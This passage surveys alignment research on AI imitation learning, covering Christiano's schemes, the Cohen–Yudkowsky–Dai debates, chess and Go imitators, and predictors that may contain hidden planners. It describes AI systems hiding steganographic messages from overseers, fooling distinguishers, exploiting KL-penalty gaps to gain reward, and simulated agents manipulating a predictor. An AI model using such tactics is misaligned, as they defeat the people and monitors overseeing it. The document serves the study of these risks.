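The game ends when one of the players is stuck. If Eva is stuck, Arthur must be doing the task. Hugh always succeeds, and Christiano assumed that Eva can tell success from failure, so she could tell a failing Arthur from Hugh. The training has failed if Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or if Arthur can't find any way to look like Hugh.

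Arthur therefore learns only what Christiano called the "intersection" of the two, which can be weaker than either. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can't move at all. More precisely, the training fails when Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two sets, where Hugh can't learn any method in one and Arthur can't learn any in the other. Christiano hoped bootstrapping would make up for the lost ability, but he was less certain that it would work here than for approval-directed agents.

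He gave a more practical example in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, which compares the game with a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. In their method, a learner searches for behaviour that a classifier can't distinguish from an expert's. Suppose the expert at a video game sometimes collects a star, and the AI can't learn how. The classifier may learn to label any player who collects a star as human. An AI trained to get that label would keep trying to collect stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score in other ways.

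In Christiano's version, the human examines the rule, stops collecting stars, and trains the classifier again. He admitted that this would usually be much harder. The human and the AI may take different paths through the game, and the human may need an AI assistant to help him move as the AI does. The human also has to understand what the classifier has learned.

If the game works, the system doesn't have to run it for every decision. Arthur usually just acts, but occasionally the system pauses before an action, asks Hugh what he would do, and has Eva guess which of the two actions is Arthur's. Arthur always chooses as though he were about to be tested this way. Christiano found this reassuring because only Hugh chooses actions for their effects on the world. If Eva could recognise a catastrophe, she would also know that Hugh was unlikely to have caused it, so Arthur would lose points for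 causing one.

In 2019, Cohen thought that meeting halfway seemed to get the worst of both worlds, or at least to do no better than imitation. That seems too harsh for the block-stacking example, since Hugh's slower demonstration does produce a robot that can stack the blocks. Cohen also suggested that Arthur would have an incentive to take over the world and switch Eva off. He withdrew this objection for existing systems of this kind, in which the imitator receives corrections from the judge but has no beliefs about the judge as something in the world. The method still protects the user only against differences that Eva can detect.

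### How to tell whether a copy is good

Jessica Taylor considered this problem with judges in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, which compares two ways to train a system to answer questions as a person would.

In adversarial training, an imitator produces answers and a distinguisher tries to tell them from a person's, much as Eva does. Some failures are easy to detect. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the imitator can't, the distinguisher only has to check the grid. If there is an efficient way to imitate the person, the imitator can get a good score by finding it. But the imitator may still differ from the person in ways that are important and hard to detect. Taylor's example was an imitator that produces photos of cat drawings, as people do, but hides messages in them.

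Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues explained in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) that an overseer more intelligent than the AI would not necessarily help. An AI might hide encrypted messages in the lowest-order bits of its cat pictures, where an honest picture would have random noise. An overseer who knows the key for encrypting such messages but not the key for decrypting them has no effective way to tell a message from noise.

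Taylor considered retrodiction as an alternative. The imitator assigns a probability to each possible answer, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the person's real answer. An imitator that expected every picture to contain a message would assign hardly any probability to the pictures people actually take, and would score badly, so Taylor thought retrodiction avoided the problem of hidden messages. But a low score could mean either that the imitator is bad or that the person is unpredictable, so trainers may not notice that the imitator can't solve Sudoku. Taylor also knew of no guarantee that behaviour that is easy to imitate is easy to describe with probabilities.

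Retrodiction protects less against hidden messages when they are rare. If an imitator hides a message in one picture in a thousand and is otherwise perfect, its score falls by only about 0.0014 bits per picture, the same penalty as for the imitation painter who sprays a neighbour's car once in a thousand jobs. Trainers would need about 7,000 pictures from the real person before the odds favoured an honest imitator over this one by a thousand to one.

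Taylor and colleagues made "robust human imitation" one of eight research problems. They wanted a measurable objective that always gives a system a higher score for imitating a person better. In their test case, a system has seen many of a person's answers to questions and must answer new ones, with a statistical guarantee that its answers eventually become reliably good.

Neither kind of training clearly provided this. A distinguisher that could judge grammar but not content would only train the imitator to write grammatical answers. Variational autoencoders, which Taylor listed as a practical example of retrodiction, can efficiently imitate a person only by using "reversible" algorithms, a fairly strict limitation. The researchers also warned that the objective might need safeguards. A system designed to find out what a trusted person would have done might perform brain surgery on that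 person to get the answer.

### The program that solves the cube and does something else

In his 2018 critique, Yudkowsky used the example of a program that solves Rubik's Cubes to explain why exactness matters so much. Developers can easily test whether such a program works and how many steps it takes, so they can train an AI to write good ones. But a program it writes might also vary the activity of the computer's memory so that it sends out mobile phone signals, and still pass every test of cube-solving.

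Yudkowsky called this the X-and-only-X problem. It is easy to check that the program does X, which here is solving the cube, but much harder to check that the AI designed it to do X and only X, because there could be any number of hidden extras. This gives an advantage to developers who don't care about safety. They can use the test for X as a training signal and let the AI find whatever scores best, while a careful team has to solve new problems before it can trust the result. Christiano described the danger slightly differently, saying that training optimises the AI only for X but is liable to produce an AI that itself optimises for something else, Y, so that its actions serve both.

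Exact imitation would avoid the problem. If a trustworthy programmer would write a cube-solver with no hidden transmitter, an exact copy of her would too, and nobody would have to think of transmitters to rule them out. This was the central idea that interested Yudkowsky in Christiano's work. He asked how quickly the protection disappears as the copy gets worse, and thought the answer depended on the kind of error.

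He expected the protection to disappear very quickly if "close" only means that the outputs differ by a small distance. If the copy's version of a 10,000-character program differs in 50 characters, the two are 99.5% identical, but a clever adversary who could choose those 50 characters might be able to do a lot of harm.

He was much more optimistic about a copy that differs from Christiano only in being 5 IQ points less intelligent. This copy might write a slower cube-solver but would be very unlikely to hide a transmitter in it. The protection would be good as long as the developers knew for certain that there was no other difference. But it is hard to find a training method that produces only this kind of error.

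Yudkowsky thought the protection vanished completely for a copy that merely passes for human when people inspect it. Such a copy could do anything its inspectors can't detect, which he said "covers an enormous amount of lethal territory". Adversarial training has the same weakness, since an imitator can earn a perfect score by fooling the distinguisher.

Cohen was less worried about moderate errors, arguing in *Just Imitate Humans?* that a slight mistake about values matters less in an imitation of a person than in a reinforcement learner. He reasoned that a model that cared nothing for human life would be an extremely inaccurate copy of a person, and that because people pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, roughly accurate copies would too.

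Cohen and Hutter later developed this into a more general defence in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy in both respects, and easy to tell from a person.

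This is a good reason to expect that an AI trained only to imitate, and trained well, would not do something so unlike a person. It is less reassuring about the hidden transmitter, which is hard to notice. It also applies only if the copy is used without further training, and developers of the leading models go on to train theirs for reward.

### Keeping an agent close to an imperfect copy

Developers have used imitators to restrain this later training, penalising a text predictor trained for reward if it moves too far from the original model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that all cutting-edge language models at the time were trained in roughly this way. They argued that the penalty becomes unreliable as agents become more capable, even if the imitator predicts people extremely well.

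The trouble again comes from the order of the two distributions. Imitation keeps D(human‖copy) small and the penalty keeps D(agent‖copy) small, but safety requires limiting D(agent‖human), and neither does that. If the copy sprays a neighbour's car once in a thousand jobs, the human never does, and the agent behaves exactly like the copy, then both conditions are met but D(agent‖human) is infinite.

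A reward-seeking agent will look for such gaps. Suppose a predictor gives some weight to two theories about a person. In the first, the person goes on behaving as usual. In the second, the person behaves as usual until a particular event first happens, then does whatever earns the most reward. Both theories fit the record equally well before the event, so the predictor can't rule out the second. If the second theory takes 30 more bits to write down, the predictor gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ times as much weight as the first. The agent can then wait for the event and act on the second theory for the rest of its life, with a total penalty of about 30 bits.

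Cohen and colleagues proved a general version of this for an idealised predictor that prefers simple explanations. More data helps extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy of the model played a student in a conversation, and the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive, and it had a KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

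With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and the scoring program gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. Almost all the divergence from the original model came at the start, because once a conversation contains several empty replies, the original model assigns a higher probability to more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher could not make every reply empty, but it used most of its budget towards that end. GPT-3.5, comparing pairs of conversations, preferred the original model's teacher to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

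With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can always do something that the copy would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the copy but moved further than that from people. The harm was trivial, and the experiment did not test the claim that reward-maximising behaviour tends to be simple. But training did find and amplify an unhuman behaviour that the copy would very rarely have produced by itself, which is the kind of weakness that worried Yudkowsky.

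### A copy that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed changing the rule from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their proposal uses an imitator that asks the person when it is unsure, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*.

This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If the models assign an action probabilities of 11%, 22% and 44%, the imitator takes it 11% of the time. Because the models differ, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 100%, and the rest of the time the imitator asks the person to choose. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does, so it gives zero probability to anything the person would never do. Keeping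 an agent close to this imitator therefore keeps it at least as close to the person.

The researchers tried it on an invented travel agency with three clients, who leave if the restaurants they are sent to don't suit them. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the employee who makes the recommendations. Each run lasted 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator requested her help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

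They also proved that an event that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge, and that requests for help become rarer over time. This is the closest thing here to a mathematical version of the copycat's promise. But the bound is very loose. With the travel agency's settings, it is useful only if the event's probability under the employee has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point.

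The theorem also assumes that one of the imitator's models is exactly right. Cohen and colleagues admitted that this is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. In 2024 it was still an open question how to approximate such an imitator with a practical amount of computing. Asking for help also doesn't give a robot the skill it lacks, so a robot that can't match its teacher at stacking blocks still can't stack them on its own.

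### How much inexactness would be acceptable

Yudkowsky did not insist on perfection. He used D for whatever degree of imperfection a scheme allows, and called copies with that degree of imperfection D-imitations. New copies trained on a combination of D-imitations, which Christiano's plan requires, he called DD-imitations. He said he would start to take a practical interest in the plan if he believed all of the following:

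- Developers can build AI capable of learning both kinds of imitation before someone else's unsafe AI destroys the world.
- The imitations reliably keep the goodness of the people they copy, despite the errors.
- Together they are capable enough to perform a "pivotal act", meaning something drastic enough to remove the danger from other AI, and the good intentions of the parts still govern what the whole does.
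- Developers can either trust one powerful AI to do the imitating faithfully, or get faithful imitations out of many AIs that they mostly don't trust, without needing too many human examples or too much computing.

Yudkowsky did not see any value of D that would satisfy all the conditions at once. Allowing larger errors makes the imitations easier to build but gives less reason to think they are still good. Demanding smaller errors may require an AI powerful enough to be dangerous, and that AI would have to be made safe before anyone could use it to make safe copies. He also pointed out that developers who could trust a powerful AI to imitate faithfully might as well use the same method to make it safe at other tasks.

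Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would get around the X-and-only-X problem, but he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible and hoped to solve the problem with two other methods. The first was informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer sees enough of the AI's reasoning to notice when an action has a hidden purpose. The second was training for worst-case performance, which involves searching for situations where the AI would behave badly, or for evidence that there are none.

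With these methods, he thought the copies could be quite bad, and he expected them to "mess up all over the place". The aim was to ensure that a much less intelligent copy was still not working towards a harmful end. A cube-solver that sometimes crashes would be acceptable, but not one with a hidden transmitter. He added that if someone convinced him that either method was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

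## Is copying a person harder than outperforming one?

Yudkowsky demands a copy close enough to the person to be safe. If that is harder to build than an AI that does the job better than the person, the dangerous AI will probably come first.

### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

In the 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote that exact imitation is in general "a bigger ask than superior capability". He thought this obvious but had learned not to assume others would agree. His example was Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of Go. It is easier to build a program that beats Shusaku than one that plays so much like him that a scholar couldn't tell the difference.

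A program that only has to win can choose any good move, but an imitator has to choose Shusaku's moves about as often as he would. Suppose that in every position Shusaku plays one of two equally good moves, the first 60% of the time and the second 40%, and the copy reverses the proportions. The copy is exactly as strong as he is. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats per move, but over a hundred moves it adds up to about 8.1 nats. By then, a scholar who knew both sets of habits would typically have odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favor of the correct player.

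Yudkowsky's other example was a pocket calculator. A person is much more intelligent than a calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because they would need all of the calculator's abilities on top of their own. Similarly, an AI that could pass for human under any questioning would need every human ability that questions could test. Yudkowsky concluded that it would probably have to be smarter than any human on Earth.

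The calculator example depends on the imitator being a different kind of machine from the thing it imitates. A second calculator can imitate the first perfectly without being any smarter, so an AI that worked much as a brain does might copy a person without outperforming one. Yudkowsky answered that a system able to *learn* a perfect imitation must be able to consider candidates equivalent to whole human brains, and he didn't see how such a system could fall short of superintelligence. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, since evolution produced human brains without any intelligence of its own.

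### Which comes first

If Yudkowsky is right, a plan that needs perfect imitation has two problems. Other developers may build dangerous AI long before anyone can build the imitator. And the plan's developers would first have to make the imitator safe, which the plan can't help them do.

Yudkowsky thought that settling for a worse copy would not make the task much easier unless developers lowered their standards a long way, perhaps until the thing they were copying was no longer very intelligent, or human, or known to be trustworthy. He expected even an AI that could imitate people with an IQ of 90 thinking for a single day to be able to get things past its developers unnoticed. Christiano's plan also requires later AIs to imitate whole groups of people and machines working together, which is harder still.

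Christiano replied "Totally agree" to the claim about exact imitation, but his programme relied on informed oversight and worst-case training instead of exact copies. He accepted that inexact copies might be too incompetent to be useful, and counted on amplification to make up for this. He therefore still faces a question of timing, which is whether those methods will be ready soon enough.

### Dai's case and Cohen's replies

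Wei Dai took up the point in 2019, in the discussion of Cohen's proposal to imitate a household of people at a computer. He argued that many of the programs training might produce would have human-level ability, but very few would imitate a person accurately enough to be safe. He also expected an accurate imitation to need more specific and expensive data.

He reasoned that developers would probably get to advanced AI by running a crude process, such as evolution or the gradient-based training of neural networks, with a great deal of computing power until it produced something cleverer than itself. That cleverer system would then learn about people efficiently by observing them, so the crude process would need no data about people in particular. But to make an imitator, he thought developers would have to use the crude process to model people directly.

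Dai also thought an imitator would waste effort. A goal-directed AI needs to model people only as closely as its task requires, which is usually not very closely. An imitator has to reproduce the whole person, including errors caused by quirks of physiology or by old memories that a picture happens to trigger. For example, a goal-directed system that schedules a port's cranes may need to know roughly when the drivers take breaks, whereas a system that imitates the harbourmaster has to reproduce her dislike of one of the shipping lines.

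Cohen disagreed with most of this. A goal-directed AI has to model the world, including the people in it, while an imitator has to model a few people, including their beliefs about the world. He thought the two tasks looked about equally hard, and that planning would slow the goal-directed system down further. He also accused Dai of comparing unlike things, a general ability to plan and a predictor already trained on people. If a crude process can find a clever planner, it can find a clever predictor too, and Cohen thought the predictor would be easier to find because mimicry is much more common in nature than intelligence. An imitator also has to predict people only in the situations they will actually face, whereas a planner has to predict how they would respond to each plan it considers.

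Cohen conceded that for chess, which involves no modelling of people, learning from reward needs far less data and intelligence than imitation. He conceded a smaller advantage for driving. But he thought that to take over the world, an AI that learns from reward would have to predict how people reason strategically and what would make them suspicious. It would then have to model "the smart part of the human", just as an imitator would, and he suggested this might be the crux.

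Dai accepted this for the time being, though he still thought an AI might work out how to kill everyone without such a model. He then argued that a safe imitator has to get human values right, while a dangerous agent needs to know little more than that people's values differ from its own and that they will probably resist. Cohen answered that moderate errors about values would not make an imitator dangerous. He agreed that having to model quirks would make imitation somewhat harder, but he expected the effect to be small, because an imperfect imitator would tend to lose the quirks before anything that mattered to the task.

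Cohen supposed that an AI needs h steps of training to predict people well, and that a goal-directed AI needs d further steps to take over the world. He thought d was much smaller than h, so the imitator would come first by only a small margin. He had in mind a careful team with some advantage in data or computing. Dai asked why this was the right comparison. He also asked how many imitators it would take to stop everyone else's AI, and what strategy they would use, if each was only as good as a person at things like phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or running harmful software).

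Cohen used the same h for both kinds of AI. But if a goal-directed AI needs only a rougher model of people, which takes h′ steps, it arrives first whenever h′ + d is less than h. Dai's points about values and quirks are reasons to think h′ is smaller than h, while Cohen's are reasons to think the two are nearly equal.

### Go without human games

Go and chess allow a direct test, because researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how often it chooses the move a person chose. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Given only the rules, the program learned Go by playing against itself. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in a large collection of human games.

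The network trained on human Go games predicted 54.3% of the moves in a set of professional games. After three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached 51.3%. The human-trained network was better at imitating people and at first also played better, but the self-taught player surpassed its playing strength within 24 hours. After three days, the self-taught player won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

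This gives Yudkowsky's example limited support. The self-taught network easily reached superhuman play from the rules of the game, at a time when the best available predictor of human moves was still wrong almost half the time. It also didn't get there by first learning to play as humans do. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only late in its training, though these long capturing sequences are among the first things human players learn.

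The 54.3% figure doesn't measure how far the imitator was from an exact copy, though. If Shusaku plays one move 60% of the time in a given position and another 40%, even a perfect model of him can predict his move only 60% of the time. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy for professional Go. The human-trained network had also learned from amateurs, and it did better on amateur games it had not seen, predicting 60.4% of the moves.

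Go programmers have since built something closer to what Yudkowsky described. In 2024 the open-source program KataGo gained a network for predicting human moves, and according to *KataGo v1.15.x*, users can set it to imitate professional play from any year back to 1800. That range includes Shusaku's whole career. But the network learns how professionals of the time typically played, while a scholar of Shusaku would want to know how he differed from them.

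### Chess programs that make human mistakes

Chess offers much more data, from players of every skill level. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how well strong chess engines predict the moves of ordinary players on the site Lichess. They sorted players into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and used about 500,000 positions from each. They then trained nine networks, all called Maia, to predict the next human move, each on 12 million games by players in one band.

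| Program | Players it predicted best | Share of their moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, deepest search in the test | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela, strongest version in the test | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Leela, an open-source chess program built on the same principles as AlphaGo Zero, can go from random moves to superhuman strength in twelve million games of self-play. Maia, which was trained on the same number of human games to predict people's moves, correctly predicts a little over half of the moves of ordinary club players.

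Weakening an engine did not make it play like a weaker person. Every version of Stockfish, however shallow its search, predicted strong players' moves better than weak players' moves. One version of Leela matched 40% of human moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Each Maia model best predicted the moves of players near the skill level it had learned from. Performing well and acting like a person are therefore largely separate achievements, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

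Imitators have improved slowly since then. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compared several on 884,049 positions. The original Maia networks predicted 51.6% of the moves, Maia-2 (2024) 52.0%, and the new Maia-3 57.1%. These figures can't be compared with those from 2020, which came from a different test set.

Some of the improvement came from information that is irrelevant to playing well. The current position is almost all a player needs to choose the best move, but the move a person actually makes may also depend on a plan from several moves ago or on running out of time. Monroe and colleagues found that showing the network the previous seven positions substantially improved its predictions. *Otter* (2026) describes a chess model that predicted 47.6% of human moves from the position alone and 55.2% when it also had the clock and the history of the game. This is good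 evidence for Dai's claim that an imitator must spend effort on details a goal-directed system can ignore.

### Does the imitator have to be stronger?

The calculator argument also implies that an imitator needs the abilities of whatever it copies, but this has little practical effect when copying chess players of ordinary strength. In 2020, adding a search of possible continuations made Maia's predictions of human moves less accurate by 5 to 10 percentage points. Club players don't calculate like an engine, so this kind of search doesn't help predict their moves.

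The prediction holds up for the best players, who do calculate. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave Maia-3 access to Stockfish's evaluations of the moves it rated as likely. For blitz players rated above 3000, this raised the share of moves Maia-3 predicted correctly from 60.1% to 66.1%. The benefit was tiny for players rated between 2500 and 2800. Copying an elite player apparently does require starting with a system that can calculate at an elite level or better.

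Data on elite players is also harder to find. Carlson found that computer programs and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made up 76% to 98% of the unfiltered data for play above 3000. After he removed them, his test group at that level had only 105 people.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a single network that imitates chess players of whatever rating it is given. The researchers chose positions where it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one, then tested whether simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, from its internal states. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whatever the rating, so the network still represents the threat when it imitates a beginner who misses it.

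Next, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns those internal states into moves. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves in these positions from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 set to play badly is thus a much stronger player than it appears to be, which is roughly what Yudkowsky said about a person imitating a calculator. However, Maia-2 also has to imitate good players, so it needed the knowledge anyway. The experiment doesn't show that a network trained only on beginners would have to know more than beginners do. (Whether hidden ability of this kind is dangerous is a matter for the next section.)

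All these networks imitate typical players of a certain standard. Copying one particular person, as Shusaku's scholar would demand, is harder, and no new games can be collected from Shusaku, who died in 1862. Carlson reports that in earlier work, retraining Maia on a single player's games raised its accuracy in predicting that player's moves by 4 to 5 percentage points, but it needed at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games it didn't work, and the ordinary Maia was often better. A later method that starts from similar players needs only about 20 games. But in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), retraining Maia-2 on individuals improved its average accuracy by just 0.5%.

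In both games, an AI that outperforms people came well before anything close to an exact copy of a person. This is partly because more people wanted strong engines than human-like ones, and far more work went into building them. But imitation was useful early on. The first AlphaGo learned to predict expert moves before it learned from its own games, and in 2017 the human-trained network was ahead of the self-taught one for most of the first day of training.

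### Language models reversed the order

With language, imitation came first. Developers had models that could continue almost any kind of human text years before they had agents that could carry out long tasks. Chess provides one measure of how broad the imitation was. On the test that Monroe and colleagues used, GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted 53.7% of human moves, more than Maia-2, which researchers had built for the purpose. However, GPT-3.5 was thousands of times larger and could see the earlier moves of the game.

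Training on the enormous amount of text that people had already written for other reasons became the practical route to general ability. Dai had expected a crude training process to produce capable AI without data about people in particular, and had expected such data to be expensive. For broad imitation, he was wrong about both. The success of training on text is strong evidence against any version of the timing objection in which useful imitation must come after powerful goal-directed AI.

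It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about exact imitation. Newer language models predict text better than their predecessors did, so the earlier ones were not perfect copies. Nobody knows how much of the remaining error comes from the unpredictability of the text itself, so nobody can say how close the latest models are to a perfect copy. These models also learn from millions of authors, most of whom nobody has checked for trustworthiness. A detailed record of how one trusted person would act in every situation that matters is still as hard to obtain as Dai supposed.

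The remaining version of the objection, which matters most for safety, is about copies that are inexact but good enough to trust. I don't think the order of events settles it, because people who disagree about how much error is tolerable will also disagree about whether such copies have arrived. Anyone who shares Cohen's view that moderate errors are fairly harmless can say that language models came close before strong agents existed. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that a copy has to do more than pass for human.

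Even on Cohen's view, the early arrival of imitators has improved safety less than it might have. He hoped a careful team could use them before anyone else had a dangerous agent. But a model that has learned to predict people is also a very good starting point for building an agent, and every leading developer has used such models that way. If d is as small as Cohen thought, agents built from an imitator will follow soon after it.

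## Would a good predictor of people contain a dangerous planner?

Every imitation scheme relies on a predictor, a system that estimates what a person would do next. In February 2016 Jessica Taylor posted notes of a conversation with other MIRI researchers that cast doubt on whether such a system is harmless, even though it only has to predict correctly. The concern was that people plan, so a system that predicts them well must contain something that plans, and if nobody designs that part, training produces it without anyone seeing it.

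*User:IssaRice/AI safety/Possibility of act-based agents*, a page of Rice's notes on a wiki, quotes the central passage. A predictor of a person in a room must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery", such as a model of the person as a roughly rational agent. Consequentialist reasoning here means choosing steps, including steps of thought, for their likely results. If the predictor simulates such agents in enough detail, they might try to break out of the system.

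### Why predicting a planner takes planning

Suppose a predictor has to give the footbridge design an engineer would produce after two weeks of work. It can easily produce something that looks like her design, but the beam sizes will be wrong unless it works out the loads. The engineer would have to decide which loads to calculate first, which designs to drop and when to stop. A predictor with limited computing power has to make similar choices, and if it makes them badly, it will run out of time before it gets near her answer.

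Taylor explained the reasoning in the thread beneath her notes, paraphrasing Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. A predictor could in theory simulate the engineer's brain, but that would take far too much computing. It is more likely to infer the engineer's goal and use its own planning ability to work out how to reach it. Anyone relying on the result would need to understand that ability, including the decision theory behind it (its rules for choosing between options). People who study correct planning still had unsolved problems in that area.

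Another participant saw no reason to treat planners as special. An AI can learn to predict the weather without a built-in weather module, and a rough model of a person, much simpler than a whole brain, can predict much of what the person does. Taylor answered that it matters how long the person thinks. Shallow pattern recognition might predict what someone will say after a minute's thought, but she didn't expect primitive planning to be enough for original research that takes more than an hour.

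The chess results in the previous section fit her answer, since an engine's calculations helped predict the very best blitz players but not club players. A predictor seems to need more planning when the person it predicts plans more.

Later in the thread, Taylor conceded that training could produce a planner without anyone understanding how it planned. She said the more controversial claim was that developers need to understand planning to train *safe* predictors. She thought a very accurate predictor would be safe, but worried about one that was only fairly accurate, because it might be excellent at planning towards an objective and mediocre at working out which objective the person has. The footbridge predictor might guess right throughout its training, then meet an unfamiliar brief, assume that the engineer wants the cheapest bridge that will pass inspection, and produce a very good plan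 for that.

In Taylor's extreme example, the system has its own objective and chooses predictions that serve it, so its predictions are right except when a wrong one would advance that objective. She added that she wasn't completely sold on the argument and was trying to put it as strongly as she could.

### Where Christiano stopped

Christiano wrote a long reply in the same thread, which restates the argument roughly as follows:

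1. People solve hard problems partly by consequentialist reasoning, for instance about which strategy to try and what to pay attention to.
2. Some prediction problems don't require it, though nobody knows exactly which. Christiano mentioned a suggestion by Ilya Sutskever that developers can directly train a system to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second.
3. Predicting an intelligent agent is a problem that does require it.
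4. A safety scheme that "just" needs a predictor of people has therefore not necessarily made the problem simpler. Building the predictor probably means building some kind of consequentialist reasoning, with as many opportunities for disaster as building any other general AI.
5. Leaving that reasoning out of the design makes things worse, because a blind search will put it in anyway and nobody will understand how it works.

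He thought this was "mostly right" and that many thoughtful machine learning researchers would agree with the substance. He disagreed with the conclusions MIRI drew about what safety researchers should work on.

MIRI wanted a better theory of rational agents first. One reason was that an agent with a bad decision theory may examine it and decide to keep it, so designers need to choose the right one at the start. Christiano answered that an act-based agent can start with a bad decision theory and still end up with a good one, because it defers to people. He considered this a central advantage of his approach and thought nobody had offered a strong response to it. MIRI's other reason was the chance of philosophical surprises, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences. Christiano replied that such surprises looked much less urgent than controlling AI, and that people might handle them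 about as badly as an act-based AI would.

He listed another reason but did not answer it. If developers don't understand how effective decision-making should work, the AIs whose reasoning they understand will tend to lose to AIs whose reasoning they don't. This is the competitiveness problem again, and it seems the hardest of the three for him, since his own schemes had to be both understandable and competitive.

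He argued that the alignment problem was already unsolved for existing reinforcement learning systems, and he wanted to try to solve it there before worrying about techniques nobody had invented. He complained that Yudkowsky kept dismissing work on deep learning without engaging with the most plausible scenario, in which developers use reinforcement learning to teach agents how to think.

Christiano accepted the five steps, however, and so gave up the idea that a predictor of people is safe because it only predicts. He needed a way to supervise its internal reasoning. Taylor took this to be the purpose of Christiano's internal approval-direction, in which the overseer also judges the intermediate steps so that the system plans in ways people can follow. Rice adds that Christiano wanted the overseer to be much smarter than the agent in training, which would make hidden planners easier to detect.

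### Agents inside a predictor's hypotheses

In 2016 Christiano also described a stranger way for a predictor to end up with agents inside it. His argument is about an idealised predictor that treats every computer program as a potential explanation of its data. It gives a program ℓ bits long a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards the programs that fail to reproduce the data so far, then predicts what comes next by averaging the predictions of the rest in proportion to their weights. Theorists call this procedure Solomonoff induction and the starting weights the universal prior. No real computer can carry it out, but it is a standard model of ideal prediction.

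Suppose the data are the words one person types. One program that fits them simulates our universe and reads off the keystrokes at that person's keyboard. The laws of physics may be short, but specifying where and when to find the keyboard takes many bits.

A rival program simulates a different universe, in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants realise that someone elsewhere may be using a predictor of this kind to make important decisions, and that the predictor will consider programs that contain them. They want to influence those decisions, so they take control of some part of their universe that such a program might read as its output, and use it to broadcast the data that the predictor might be receiving. They guess these data at random, but some of them will guess correctly, and the programs containing those guesses will fit the past data perfectly. Then the inhabitants change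 the broadcast at a moment they choose, which changes the predictor's output, perhaps into the code for an AI that serves them.

How worrying this is depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose, for illustration, that the honest program needs 300 bits for physics and 100 to locate the keyboard, for a total of 400. The rival needs 300 bits for its own physics, 20 for the output that its inhabitants control and 60 for their correct guess, for a total of 380. The rival then has about a million times the honest program's weight. If the guess takes 100 bits instead of 60, the rival's total rises to 420 and it has about a millionth of the honest program's weight.

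Cohen and Hutter think the guess takes many bits. The inhabitants also have to pick out the right keyboard, which is just as hard for them as for the honest program. They can save bits only by restricting their guesses to worlds where a prediction is important and open to manipulation. But Cohen and Hutter argue that a program that chose directly from those worlds, without simulating any inhabitants, would be much shorter. They also point out that if the explanation with the inhabitants were the simplest, people ought to believe it about their own lifetime of observations.

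Christiano had already answered a version of this in a 2021 exchange with Cohen. He argued that a program that picks out important worlds directly has to define "important", whereas a program containing intelligent beings can leave them to work that out. He found it extremely likely that something they could control would be easier to specify. Cohen replied that the beings don't know which part of their universe the program reads, and that the chance of their acting on a correct guess is lower than the chance of the guess being correct. Christiano countered that they exist in many programs with different outputs and need to influence only a few. Both were estimating the lengths of programs that nobody can write down, and neither could prove his estimate.

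The argument is weaker for real AI than for the ideal predictor, because a trained network cannot simulate a universe for billions of years to predict the next word. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considered the argument only possibly correct for the advanced systems people will actually build. But the argument gives a clear example of a hypothesis that fits all past data and is still dangerous, so testing a predictor against past data cannot be enough to make it trustworthy.

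### Finding an honest predictor among a million

In his 2018 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he believed that an AI able to imitate people closely would be powerful enough to do things without its developers noticing. To get a trustworthy imitation, they would need to train the AI using predictors they couldn't trust. They couldn't let such a predictor choose which questions to ask people, since it might use the questions to do harm, so it would have to learn from examples that someone else had chosen.

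He described a scheme that he attributed to Christiano:

1. Train a million capable predictors, varied enough that at least one of them has the single goal of predicting faithfully.
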